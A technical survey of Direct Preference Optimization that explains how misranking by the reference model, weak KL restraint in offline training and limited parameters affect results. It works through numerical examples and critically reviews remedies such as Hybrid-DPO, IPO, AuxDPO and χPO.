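In the Canberra example, the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.7, so its margin, Δ_ref, is log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25. The DPO loss depends on how far the trained model's margin, Δ_θ, has risen above Δ_ref, not on whether it is positive. When Δ_θ reaches −0.25, the loss is well below its starting value, but "Sydney" is still about 1.3 times as likely as "Canberra".

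When the reference model favours the bad answer, the gradient weight, σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), shrinks once the trained model does better than the reference, even if the trained model still favours the bad answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In the paper's example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1, so the relative margin is 2 and the weight is only 0.12. Without the reference margin, the weight would be 0.73.

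Most people train with a much smaller β, and the size of the effect depends on β times Δ_ref. At β = 0.1, the same margins give a weight of 0.45, close to the 0.52 of a loss without the reference margin. But margins of 3 nats are small for long answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured reference margins with a standard deviation of about 47 nats on a common preference dataset. A margin of that size brings the effect back:

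| β | Δ_ref | Δ_θ | DPO weight | Weight without the reference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | −47 | −5 | 0.015 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | −47 | −5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

### How common misranked pairs are

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the dispreferred one. Unlike the accuracy in DPO training logs, this measure doesn't compare the model's probabilities with the reference model's.

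On most of the common preference datasets tested, openly available chat models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies below 60%. Untuned and SFT models, the usual references, also did poorly. Further SFT on the preferred answers hardly helped, which isn't surprising, since it gives a model no information about how the two answers compare. The UltraFeedback scores look worse than they are because a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order to be counted correct, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

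Answer length explains part of the misranking. On AlpacaFarm, four tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Preferred answers are usually longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. When Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the answer's length, the same models ranked 53% or 54% of pairs correctly.

Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on the UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, an SFT model, and one trained further with SimPO. The stronger models misranked fewer pairs, but even the SimPO model misranked about 45%. SimPO trains on log-probabilities averaged over tokens, whereas these margins use totals, so differences in answer length probably explain part of that figure.

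A model can also misrank a pair and still usually answer well. Suppose a good answer has 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.0009, and a single bad answer has a probability of 0.1. The model misranks every pair that compares a good wording with the bad answer, yet it answers well 90% of the time.

### Why training rarely reverses the ranking

At the optimum, a pair's relative margin depends only on β and how often labellers agree, so if the reference model favours the wrong answer strongly enough, the fine-tuned model still will too. In the Canberra example, the reference margin is −1.25. With 73% agreement, training adds 1 to that margin at β = 1, which is too little to put "Canberra" ahead, and 2 at β = 0.5, which is enough. Chen and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for RLHF and DPO.

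This formula gives the share of AlpacaFarm pairs that a perfectly trained model would rank correctly. The share depends on β. Across a range of β values, the median was between 93% and 99% for the four tuned models, which actually ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly. The gap was smaller with length-normalised probabilities, and for one model it was only 19 points.

These ideal figures are probably too high. If all the raters of a pair agree, the formula gives an infinite margin, however bad the reference is. Chen and colleagues used an agreement rate just below 100% in such cases. But they point out that one person's choice doesn't show that everyone would choose the same way, and agreement among a few raters is only slightly better evidence.

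The training runs are more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the Anthropic dialogues with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, using three random seeds for each. They tracked 1,000 training pairs in a Pythia run. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked. The loss fell mostly because margins that were already positive widened. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

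The more strongly the reference model prefers the wrong answer, the further the loss on that pair must fall before the trained model ranks it correctly. The ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(−β·Δ_ref), where Δ_ref is the reference margin. At β = 0.1, a margin of −3 requires a loss of 0.55, not far below the starting value of 0.69. A margin of −10 requires 0.31, and a margin of −47 requires 0.009. Chen and colleagues write that even mild errors in the reference can make correction virtually impossible. That is too strong for an error of 3 nats, but an error that looks mild per token can be large in total. For example, a disadvantage of a quarter of a nat per token adds up to 50 nats over 200 tokens.

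Higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 of the Pythia model's responses at various points in training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with Δ_ref multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 0 removes the reference from the loss, and a factor of 2 doubles its influence. With larger factors, ranking accuracy and win rate stayed more closely linked. They suspect that widening margins far from the reference damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. They ran these experiments on a single dataset. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

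### Hybrid-DPO

Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the reference margin when it is positive and replacing it with zero when it is negative:

L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)) )

This method, called Hybrid-DPO, is identical to DPO on pairs the reference ranks correctly. On the others, the weight depends only on the trained model's margin. For the Canberra pair at β = 1, the first step has a weight of 0.78, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and the loss starts at 1.50 instead of 0.69.

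The change also moves the optimum. Suppose 73% of labellers choose Canberra and 27% choose Sydney. The loss drops the reference margin for the labels that favour Canberra but keeps it for those that favour Sydney, which the reference agrees with. At β = 1, the average loss is lowest when "Canberra" is about 2.1 times as likely as "Sydney", compared with 0.78 times under DPO. If the labellers split evenly, the optimum under DPO keeps the reference margin, while the optimum under Hybrid-DPO halves it. Hybrid-DPO therefore no longer has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective on these pairs.

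In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues trained the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each loss. The SFT model was the reference, β was 0.01, and all other settings were identical. They added a third run, DPO with an SFT loss on the preferred answer, after choosing the best weight for that term from five values:

| Method | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
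|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 21.9% | 24.3% |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 56.3% | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 60.4% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the Hybrid-DPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the change helped in this setting, though premature satisfaction may not be the whole explanation. The reference tends to misrank pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, so Hybrid-DPO gives more weight to pairs that favor length, whereas Park and colleagues' length penalty discourages it. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled one by 4.5, which is consistent with part of the gain coming from longer answers.

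Yuan and colleagues' headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks, comes from replacing the negative margins and making two other changes. They used a stronger reference, already trained with SimPO, and subtracted a constant of 10 nats from the relative margin, which keeps the weight higher for longer. With all three changes, the SFT model's length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3% under DPO to 34.7%. Replacing the negative margins accounts for 4.5 of those 10.4 points, and the stronger reference contributed more than the constant did.

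Yuan and colleagues also report that the method maintained or improved performance on all the other tasks they tested. The average scores support this for three of the four models. On school mathematics, however, Hybrid-DPO scored lower than DPO for three of the four models, and the largest drop was from 54.7 to 49.7.

The Hybrid-DPO paper also acknowledges a risk from wrong labels. When the reference model disagrees with a wrong label, DPO limits the damage because its weight on the pair fades, whereas Hybrid-DPO keeps pushing the model towards the wrong answer. If people or judge models mislabel many pairs, the reference is right about some of the pairs it seems to misrank.

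### Whether DPO matches RLHF only conditionally

Yang and colleagues draw a more fundamental conclusion from bad references. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

Δ_ref > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

The RLHF optimum's margin is Δ_ref + (reward difference)/β, so the optimum favours the preferred answer when Δ_ref is greater than −(reward difference)/β. In the Canberra example, the reward difference is 1 and Δ_ref is −1.25. The condition holds at β = 0.5, where the threshold is −2, and fails at β = 1, where it is −1.

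The derivation of DPO substitutes the RLHF optimum into the Bradley-Terry model. Contrary to their main argument, this is valid even if the optimum doesn't rank the pair as people do. In the example, at β = 1, the RLHF optimum gives "Canberra" 0.40 and "Sydney" 0.52, a margin of −0.25. The reference margin is −1.25. The substitution multiplies the difference between the two margins by β, whatever the sign of the optimum's margin, which gives 1 × (−0.25 + 1.25) = 1. This is the true reward difference, and it correctly predicts that 73% of labellers choose Canberra.

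In an appendix to the paper, Yang and colleagues concede this, writing that the substitution holds whatever the sign and that they need the assumption only to make the two objectives equivalent. They reason that the DPO loss on a pair always falls as Δ_θ rises, so DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, while the RLHF optimum may have a negative margin.

This is true if every label on the pair favours the same answer. But with unanimous labels, DPO and RLHF also differ when the condition holds. At β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum has a margin of 0.75, while DPO still has no finite optimum. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF agree in both cases. At β = 1, the average DPO loss at the RLHF optimum is 0.582. Raising "Canberra" to the same probability as "Sydney" would increase the loss to 0.588, because the 27% of labels that favour Sydney would add more to the average than the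 other labels would subtract.

Yang and colleagues prove their "if and only if" by using different data in each half of the proof. They assume that labels occur in Bradley-Terry proportions when showing that the condition on the reference model is sufficient, but consider only labels that favour y_w when showing that it is necessary. If either kind of data is used in both halves, the condition makes no difference to whether the optima match. Chen and colleagues' formula for the shared optimum also has no such condition.

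Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space", the set of models whose margin on a pair is above the reference margin but below zero. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens. But if Δ_ref is below the threshold, the RLHF optimum is also in that set. In the Canberra example, the optimum's margin is −0.25, which is between −1.25 and 0. A DPO run that ends at −0.25 has reached the best model under the KL-penalised objective.

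The condition identifies a limitation of that objective. When the condition fails, a model can minimise the average DPO loss and still give the bad answer more probability than the good one. Making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one then requires a smaller β, a better reference or a different objective, and switching to RLHF won't help.

In another appendix, Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF would also favour the bad answer in this situation, and they describe that as the correct trade-off for its objective. They object that nothing in the DPO loss curve reveals the problem, whereas with RLHF one can trace it to a large β or an inaccurate reward model. They are right about the loss curve, but the training code already computes Δ_θ for every pair, so logging the share of negative values would reveal the problem with almost no extra computation.

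For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The reward difference had little effect on this result because, divided by β, it averaged 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 47. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs that the reference model misranked. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an average reward difference of 0.02 would also mean that labellers choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores probably aren't on the scale that Bradley-Terry assumes.

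### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the RLHF objective: γ times the trained model's average margin over the pairs in the dataset. Despite the name, Constrained Preference Optimization rewards a positive margin and doesn't enforce one. At the new optimum, the reward difference equals β times the relative margin, minus a correction that contains the optimum's own probabilities. They approximate these with the reference probabilities, which gives the loss

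L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) − m ), where m = γ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

The number m stays fixed during training and keeps the gradient weight high until the relative margin is larger than DPO requires. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the margin at the optimum positive for every pair in the dataset. For the Canberra pair at β = 1, m is 6.43γ, and by their formula any γ above about 0.04 is enough.

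The formula behaves very differently for real text. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has 1/π_ref ≈ 10⁶⁰. With γ = 0.25, the value in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, m would be large enough to keep the weight at 1 throughout training. Their bound on the approximation error also requires γ to be smaller than the lowest reference probability times β. The reported γ makes sense only if the probabilities are on another scale, such as per-token averages, or if a constant replaces m. The constant version, which they describe as the most practical form, is DPO with a fixed target added, much like the 10 nats in Hybrid-DPO's main experiments.

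On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, slightly above SimPO's 25.9% and DPO's 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 32.6% of comparisons, while SimPO won 30.0% and DPO 28.9%. The new method's 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's but lies just above DPO's.

Yang and colleagues saw much larger differences when they deliberately damaged the reference. They fine-tuned the model on the dispreferred answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as both the reference and the starting point for training on the remaining pairs:

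| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs the reference misranked | DPO, length-controlled win rate | Constrained method, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Under both losses, many pairs first moved into the range between the reference margin and zero. Most of them soon crossed zero with the constrained loss, while many stayed negative with DPO. This shows that the constrained loss recovers better from a bad starting point, but it doesn't test the claim about equivalence. A model trained to imitate bad answers also writes worse, regardless of how it ranks answers, and any loss that moves it further from that state might help. A DPO run with a different β or learning rate would have been a useful comparison.

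The results are fairly sensitive to γ. Length-controlled win rates were 31% to 34% for γ from 0.2 to 0.4, but only about 26% at 0.10 and 0.15. A newer judge model scored these runs and those with damaged references, so the figures aren't comparable with the 26.6% above. Yang and colleagues also derive a version with hard constraints that would force every margin above a chosen minimum, but they haven't tested it.

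In one further run, they used the plain form of Hybrid-DPO, which is the DPO loss with negative reference margins set to zero. The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for the constrained method. They give no score for ordinary DPO from the undamaged model under the same judge, so it is unclear whether removing the negative margins helped in their setup. Yuan and colleagues found a gain of 4.5 points, but with a different starting model and different data. Nobody seems to have compared all three losses under the same conditions.

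## How firmly the reference holds the model in offline training

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but the DPO loss contains no KL divergence. The penalty is an average over the trained model's own answers, which offline training never samples. The reference model therefore restrains the trained model only through the answers in the dataset, and this restraint can be much weaker than the value of β suggests.

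### Answers that the data leave out

In the Canberra example at β = 0.5, with Canberra against Sydney as the only pair, two very different models have the same loss:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Relative margin | KL divergence | KL-penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| True optimum | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
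| Drifted model | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.969 | 2 | 2.11 | −1.03 |

The drifted model nearly always answers "Melbourne", and it scores far worse on the objective than an untrained model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a simpler case, in which each of two answers is preferred to the other once. Any model that makes the two equally likely minimises the loss, even if it gives a third answer almost every time.

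Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a DPO-trained model's KL divergence from the reference model has no upper limit if the reference gives some answer zero probability. Suppose that answer is Melbourne, and DPO has learned the rewards for Canberra and Sydney almost perfectly, with each implicit reward 0.01 too low. At β = 0.5, Canberra and Sydney are then each 2% less likely than at the optimum. The missing 2% has to go to Melbourne, so the KL divergence is infinite. If the reference instead gave Melbourne a more realistic probability of 10⁻²⁰, the same error would add about 0.8 nats to the divergence.

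If RLHF's learned rewards stay between −R and R, its optimum has a divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model, so the divergence can't be infinite. The optimum scores at least as well as the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so the optimum's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains. That gain is at most 2R, and the penalty is β times the divergence. Assuming bounded rewards is realistic for RLHF because reinforcement learning code usually clips or normalises them, but DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit.

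Song and colleagues express this as a difference in coverage, where C again limits how much more likely an answer can be under a model than under the reference. With both methods, the trained model falls short of the best model by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. DPO needs a C that holds for every possible model, while RLHF needs one only for models within 2R/β nats of the reference.

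This is an advantage in theory, but the guarantee can be weak in practice. With R = 1, the limit in the Canberra example is 4 nats, which the drifted model satisfies easily. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that C can be enormous even when the divergence is small. If the divergence is limited to 1 nat, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time could still be up to about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference.

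Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise another objection in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*: the proof shows that bad models with a low loss exist, but it isn't clear that DPO would ever produce one. For example, if the three answers had independent raw scores, the probabilities at a relative margin of 2 would be 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11, and the model would score 0.39, almost as high as the optimum.

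Networks with shared weights can do worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests this with a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each step. The researchers fine-tuned it on three example sequences and then on a single preference pair. With DPO and two related losses, much of the probability moved to a few sequences that weren't in the pair. Results varied considerably between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. A single pair is extremely little data, but real datasets also cover a tiny fraction of possible answers.

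Shared weights can also move probability to a better answer. Song and colleagues describe three answers with the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a model that learns one weight per feature. Suppose labellers prefer the second answer to the third. Training raises the first weight and lowers the second, which favours the first answer most. If all three start at one third, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 by the time the second is 2.7 times as likely as the third. If the first answer is the best one, likelihood displacement has helped, because DPO has made that answer the most likely without any data on it. The loss would be the same if the first answer were the worst.

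### Labels that always agree

Even with better coverage, β wouldn't keep the model close to the reference if the labels always agree, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. Collecting a few more labels per pair doesn't reliably reveal disagreement. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that β can fail to keep a DPO-trained model close to its reference. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and labellers always prefer the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer every time, whether β is 0.01 or 100. They suspect that RLHF suffers less because people regularise the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps it from reaching the infinite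 rewards that would fit such labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection, although stopping early still helps.

The underlying problem is that the Bradley-Terry reward is the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% therefore increases the reward about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. As the probability approaches 100%, the reward grows without limit and eventually outweighs any KL penalty.

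Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead maximises the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1, minus τ times the KL divergence. Here τ plays the part of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that one can optimise this objective with a squared loss on each pair:

L_IPO = ( Δ_θ − Δ_ref − 1/(2τ) )²

The loss is lowest at a relative margin of 1/(2τ), which is 1 at τ = 0.5. Training widens the margin when it is below this target and narrows it when it is above, whereas DPO never narrows the margin on a pair with unanimous labels. In the case with two equally likely answers, the optimum gives the preferred one a probability of 0.52 at τ = 5, 0.73 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference, as intended. If a fraction p of labellers prefer one answer, the target shrinks to (2p − 1)/(2τ).

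One small experiment trained a three-answer model on one label for each of the three possible pairs, with labels that ranked the answers consistently. DPO converged to always giving the top answer at every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as τ increased. The training ran for 18,000 steps on three comparisons, far more than any practical run would spend on each pair, so a normal run usually ends long before DPO reaches this result.

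IPO also has drawbacks. With one label per pair, it sets the same target for a clear preference as for a near tie. Chen and colleagues point out that the target must be large enough to overcome the reference model's errors. In the Canberra example, the reference margin is −1.25, so a target of 1 still leaves "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra".

IPO does not solve the coverage problem either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling (2023)* observes that the loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from the reference. For example, at τ = 0.5, a model with probabilities of 0.0078 for Canberra, 0.010 for Sydney and 0.982 for Melbourne has an IPO loss of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that IPO has infinitely many optima when the data cover only two of three answers.

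Unanimous labels and answers missing from the data are worse in combination. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, and even preferred answers often end up with a probability near zero. The Canberra pair shows how this can happen. With unanimous labels at β = 0.5, a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001, "Sydney" 10⁻¹² and "Melbourne" the rest has a loss of only 0.00002, compared with 0.313 on the same label for the true optimum with a reward gap of 1.

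### Too few parameters to fit the preferences

Even with good coverage and unlimited realistic labels, DPO can make a model worse. Gopalan and colleagues prove this with three answers and a model that has one adjustable parameter, θ. Suppose the answers are Australian cities, with true rewards of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. θ starts at zero. Raising it by 1 adds 1 to Sydney's raw score, subtracts 1 from Canberra's and leaves Melbourne's unchanged.

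This model can't represent the true rewards. It can make Sydney likelier than Melbourne only by making Canberra less likely than both. Labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model favour Sydney over Melbourne 73% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are between those two, DPO fits them by setting θ to 1/β, and the few comparisons with Canberra hardly matter. At β = 1, the possible outcomes are:

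| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs Sydney against Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Best θ for the KL-penalised objective | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, the best answer has lost most of its probability, and the average reward is lower than before training. RLHF with the correct rewards can't lower the average reward, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty. RLHF would move θ in the opposite direction, to about −1.

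In general, DPO finds the representable reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the true rewards are representable, the weights don't matter and DPO finds the right model. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO can fail even with coverage, which holds here because no model can make an answer more than three times as likely as the reference does. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which says that DPO succeeds if there is coverage and the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's answers. A one-parameter model can't meet the second condition.

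It is harder to tell how much this matters for language models. They have billions of parameters, usually far more than there are preference pairs, so they can often fit every label in the dataset. But they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can't represent every reward function. A short run with a low learning rate also reaches only a small part of the models those parameters can represent.

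### Auxiliary rewards in AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number δ, which the code adds to its implicit reward. The loss on a pair becomes

L = −log σ( r_w − r_l + δ_w − δ_l )

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards. If δ could take any value, it could explain all the labels by itself and the model would learn nothing. So the loss includes a penalty, λ times the squared length of the average of δ · ∇log π_ref(y|x) over the dataset. The penalty is zero for corrections that wouldn't change the direction in which RLHF first moves the model.

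In the three-city example, such corrections must be equal for Canberra and Sydney, so AuxDPO can add 1.5 to both. With θ = −0.5 at β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, and the corrected rewards are 2, 1 and 0, which match the true rewards exactly. The corrected rewards fit the labels perfectly, so it no longer matters that some comparisons are rare. The average reward is 1.20, short of the best possible 1.42, because the theory uses a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

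The method may work differently in a large model. When the model has more parameters than the dataset has answers, the gradients of those answers will usually be linearly independent, and then the penalty is zero only if every δ is zero. AuxDPO then differs from DPO only to the extent that a small λ allows nonzero δ, so the proof is of little use for predicting what happens in practice.

The reported results are good all the same. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. They then measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro:

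| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

They also tested how well models ranked the answers in RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. Accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro pairs. A gain of 14 points on an exam after training on general preference data is surprisingly large, and some of it may come from better formatted answers rather than better knowledge. The experiments are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works than that limited parameters explain DPO's failures.

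### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises and then falls as reinforcement learning exploits an imperfect reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* shows that the same happens with offline methods, even though they never query a separate reward model.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference up to a point and then declined. Runs that drifted far from the reference usually did best after only a quarter of an epoch and got worse over the rest of it, so repeated examples can't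 explain why the decline began.

The smallest model drifted furthest at a given β and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The largest was more robust and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. IPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did at the same setting. Since IPO differs from DPO mainly in having a finite target, this is decent evidence that unlimited margins are part of the problem. But the smaller models still over-optimised with IPO, as one would expect if missing answers also contribute.

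Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted win rates among models of the same size, so ordinary training logs give little warning of a decline in win rates. As the log-probability of the preferred answers fell, win rates first improved and then declined, much as they did with increasing KL divergence, so a drop in that log-probability isn't a simple warning sign either.

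Park and colleagues' length penalty changed the relation between divergence and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for weaker models and for runs held close to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length, which are misleading outside the training data. They saw similar declines with Gemma-2-2B on the Anthropic dialogues, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summaries. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 in place of human judges throughout.

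### Measuring the distance in other ways

One way to tighten the hold is to add a term that measures the distance from the reference model. The choice of distance matters:

| Distance from the reference model | True optimum | Drifted model | Optimum with 1% moved to an absurd answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.47 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Forward KL, averaged over the reference model's answers | 0.42 | 3.20 | 0.43 |
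| Chi-squared | 1.26 | 8.39 | 10¹⁶ |

The last column assumes that the absurd answer has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. Reverse KL is the divergence in the RLHF objective. Forward KL swaps the two models, so one can estimate it from answers sampled once from the reference model before training. Several groups, including Fisch and colleagues, have proposed adding forward KL to DPO. Adding it amounts to SFT on the reference model's own answers.

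Forward KL would be large for the drifted model, because that model has nearly stopped giving the reference model's usual answers. But it hardly changes when a little probability moves to an absurd answer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that DPO with a forward KL term can still over-optimise. Earlier proofs that this method is safe assumed that the set of models available to training is convex, meaning roughly that a blend of two available models is also available. Real networks with a fixed number of weights don't satisfy this assumption.

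Huang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation is avoidable, and that it occurs because existing methods waste information in the data, not because the data contain too little. They propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own answers, minus 1. They call the average before subtracting 1 the coverage coefficient.

The coefficient limits the effect of errors in the learned reward. If the mean squared error on the reference model's answers is ε, the average error on the trained model's answers is at most √(coefficient × ε). With a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), this limit is 0.15 for the true optimum in the Canberra example and 0.31 for the drifted model. Penalizing the coefficient therefore makes training more conservative where the reward is least reliable. KL divergence provides no similar limit, because a model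 can have a small divergence and a very large coefficient.

A chi-squared penalty also helps with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues described. The model that gives an extreme answer once in 100,000 responses has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so any reasonable penalty would rule it out. The penalty still fails if the tail is heavy enough to give the reward infinite variance.

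Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If we add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty and repeat DPO's derivation, the loss becomes

L = −log σ( β(φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)) ), with φ(z) = log z + z

where z is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for each answer. DPO has the same loss with φ(z) = log z. The extra z makes little difference for answers that have become less likely, but it dominates for those that have become much more likely.

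Suppose one labeller compares Sydney with Melbourne and prefers Sydney. At β = 0.5, the drifted model has a loss of 3.3 on this label under DPO and 8.1 under χPO, so a single comparison with an inflated answer adds much more to the loss under χPO. The number of labels χPO needs to match a good model depends on that model's coverage coefficient, which is 2.26 for the true optimum. Earlier results for DPO depend instead on the coefficient of the worst model available, which is 10 in this example, for a model that always answers "Melbourne".

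The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the pairs come from the reference model, so any answer the reference often gives will eventually appear in the data. If no pair includes Melbourne, the data provide no more information about it to χPO than to DPO, and a model much like the drifted one still has a low loss. At β = 0.1, a preferred answer that becomes 50 times as likely gains about 5 points of implicit reward, enough to end most of the push on its pair. In a 200-token answer, that 50-fold increase is a change of only 0.02 nats per token, so χPO probably needs a much smaller β than DPO to change long answers noticeably.

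### Sampling from the model during training

Fresh samples address the coverage problem more directly, because a model that has drifted towards "Melbourne" will produce "Melbourne" when sampled. Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO), adds λ times the reverse KL divergence to the DPO loss. Each step computes the ordinary loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples the current model's answers to some prompts and uses their log-ratios to push the model back towards the reference. These answers need no labels or reward model.

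They tested it on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge and three random seeds:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The explicit term substantially reduced the drift and improved the summaries. When the researchers trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, the term also kept it closer to the reference than DPO did. But a divergence of 49 nats is still large for summaries of at most 53 tokens, so λ reduces the drift without firmly limiting it.

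The gains on general chat were smaller. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their hybrid method reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% with DPO and 26.0% before training. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the explicit term in the hybrid method left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

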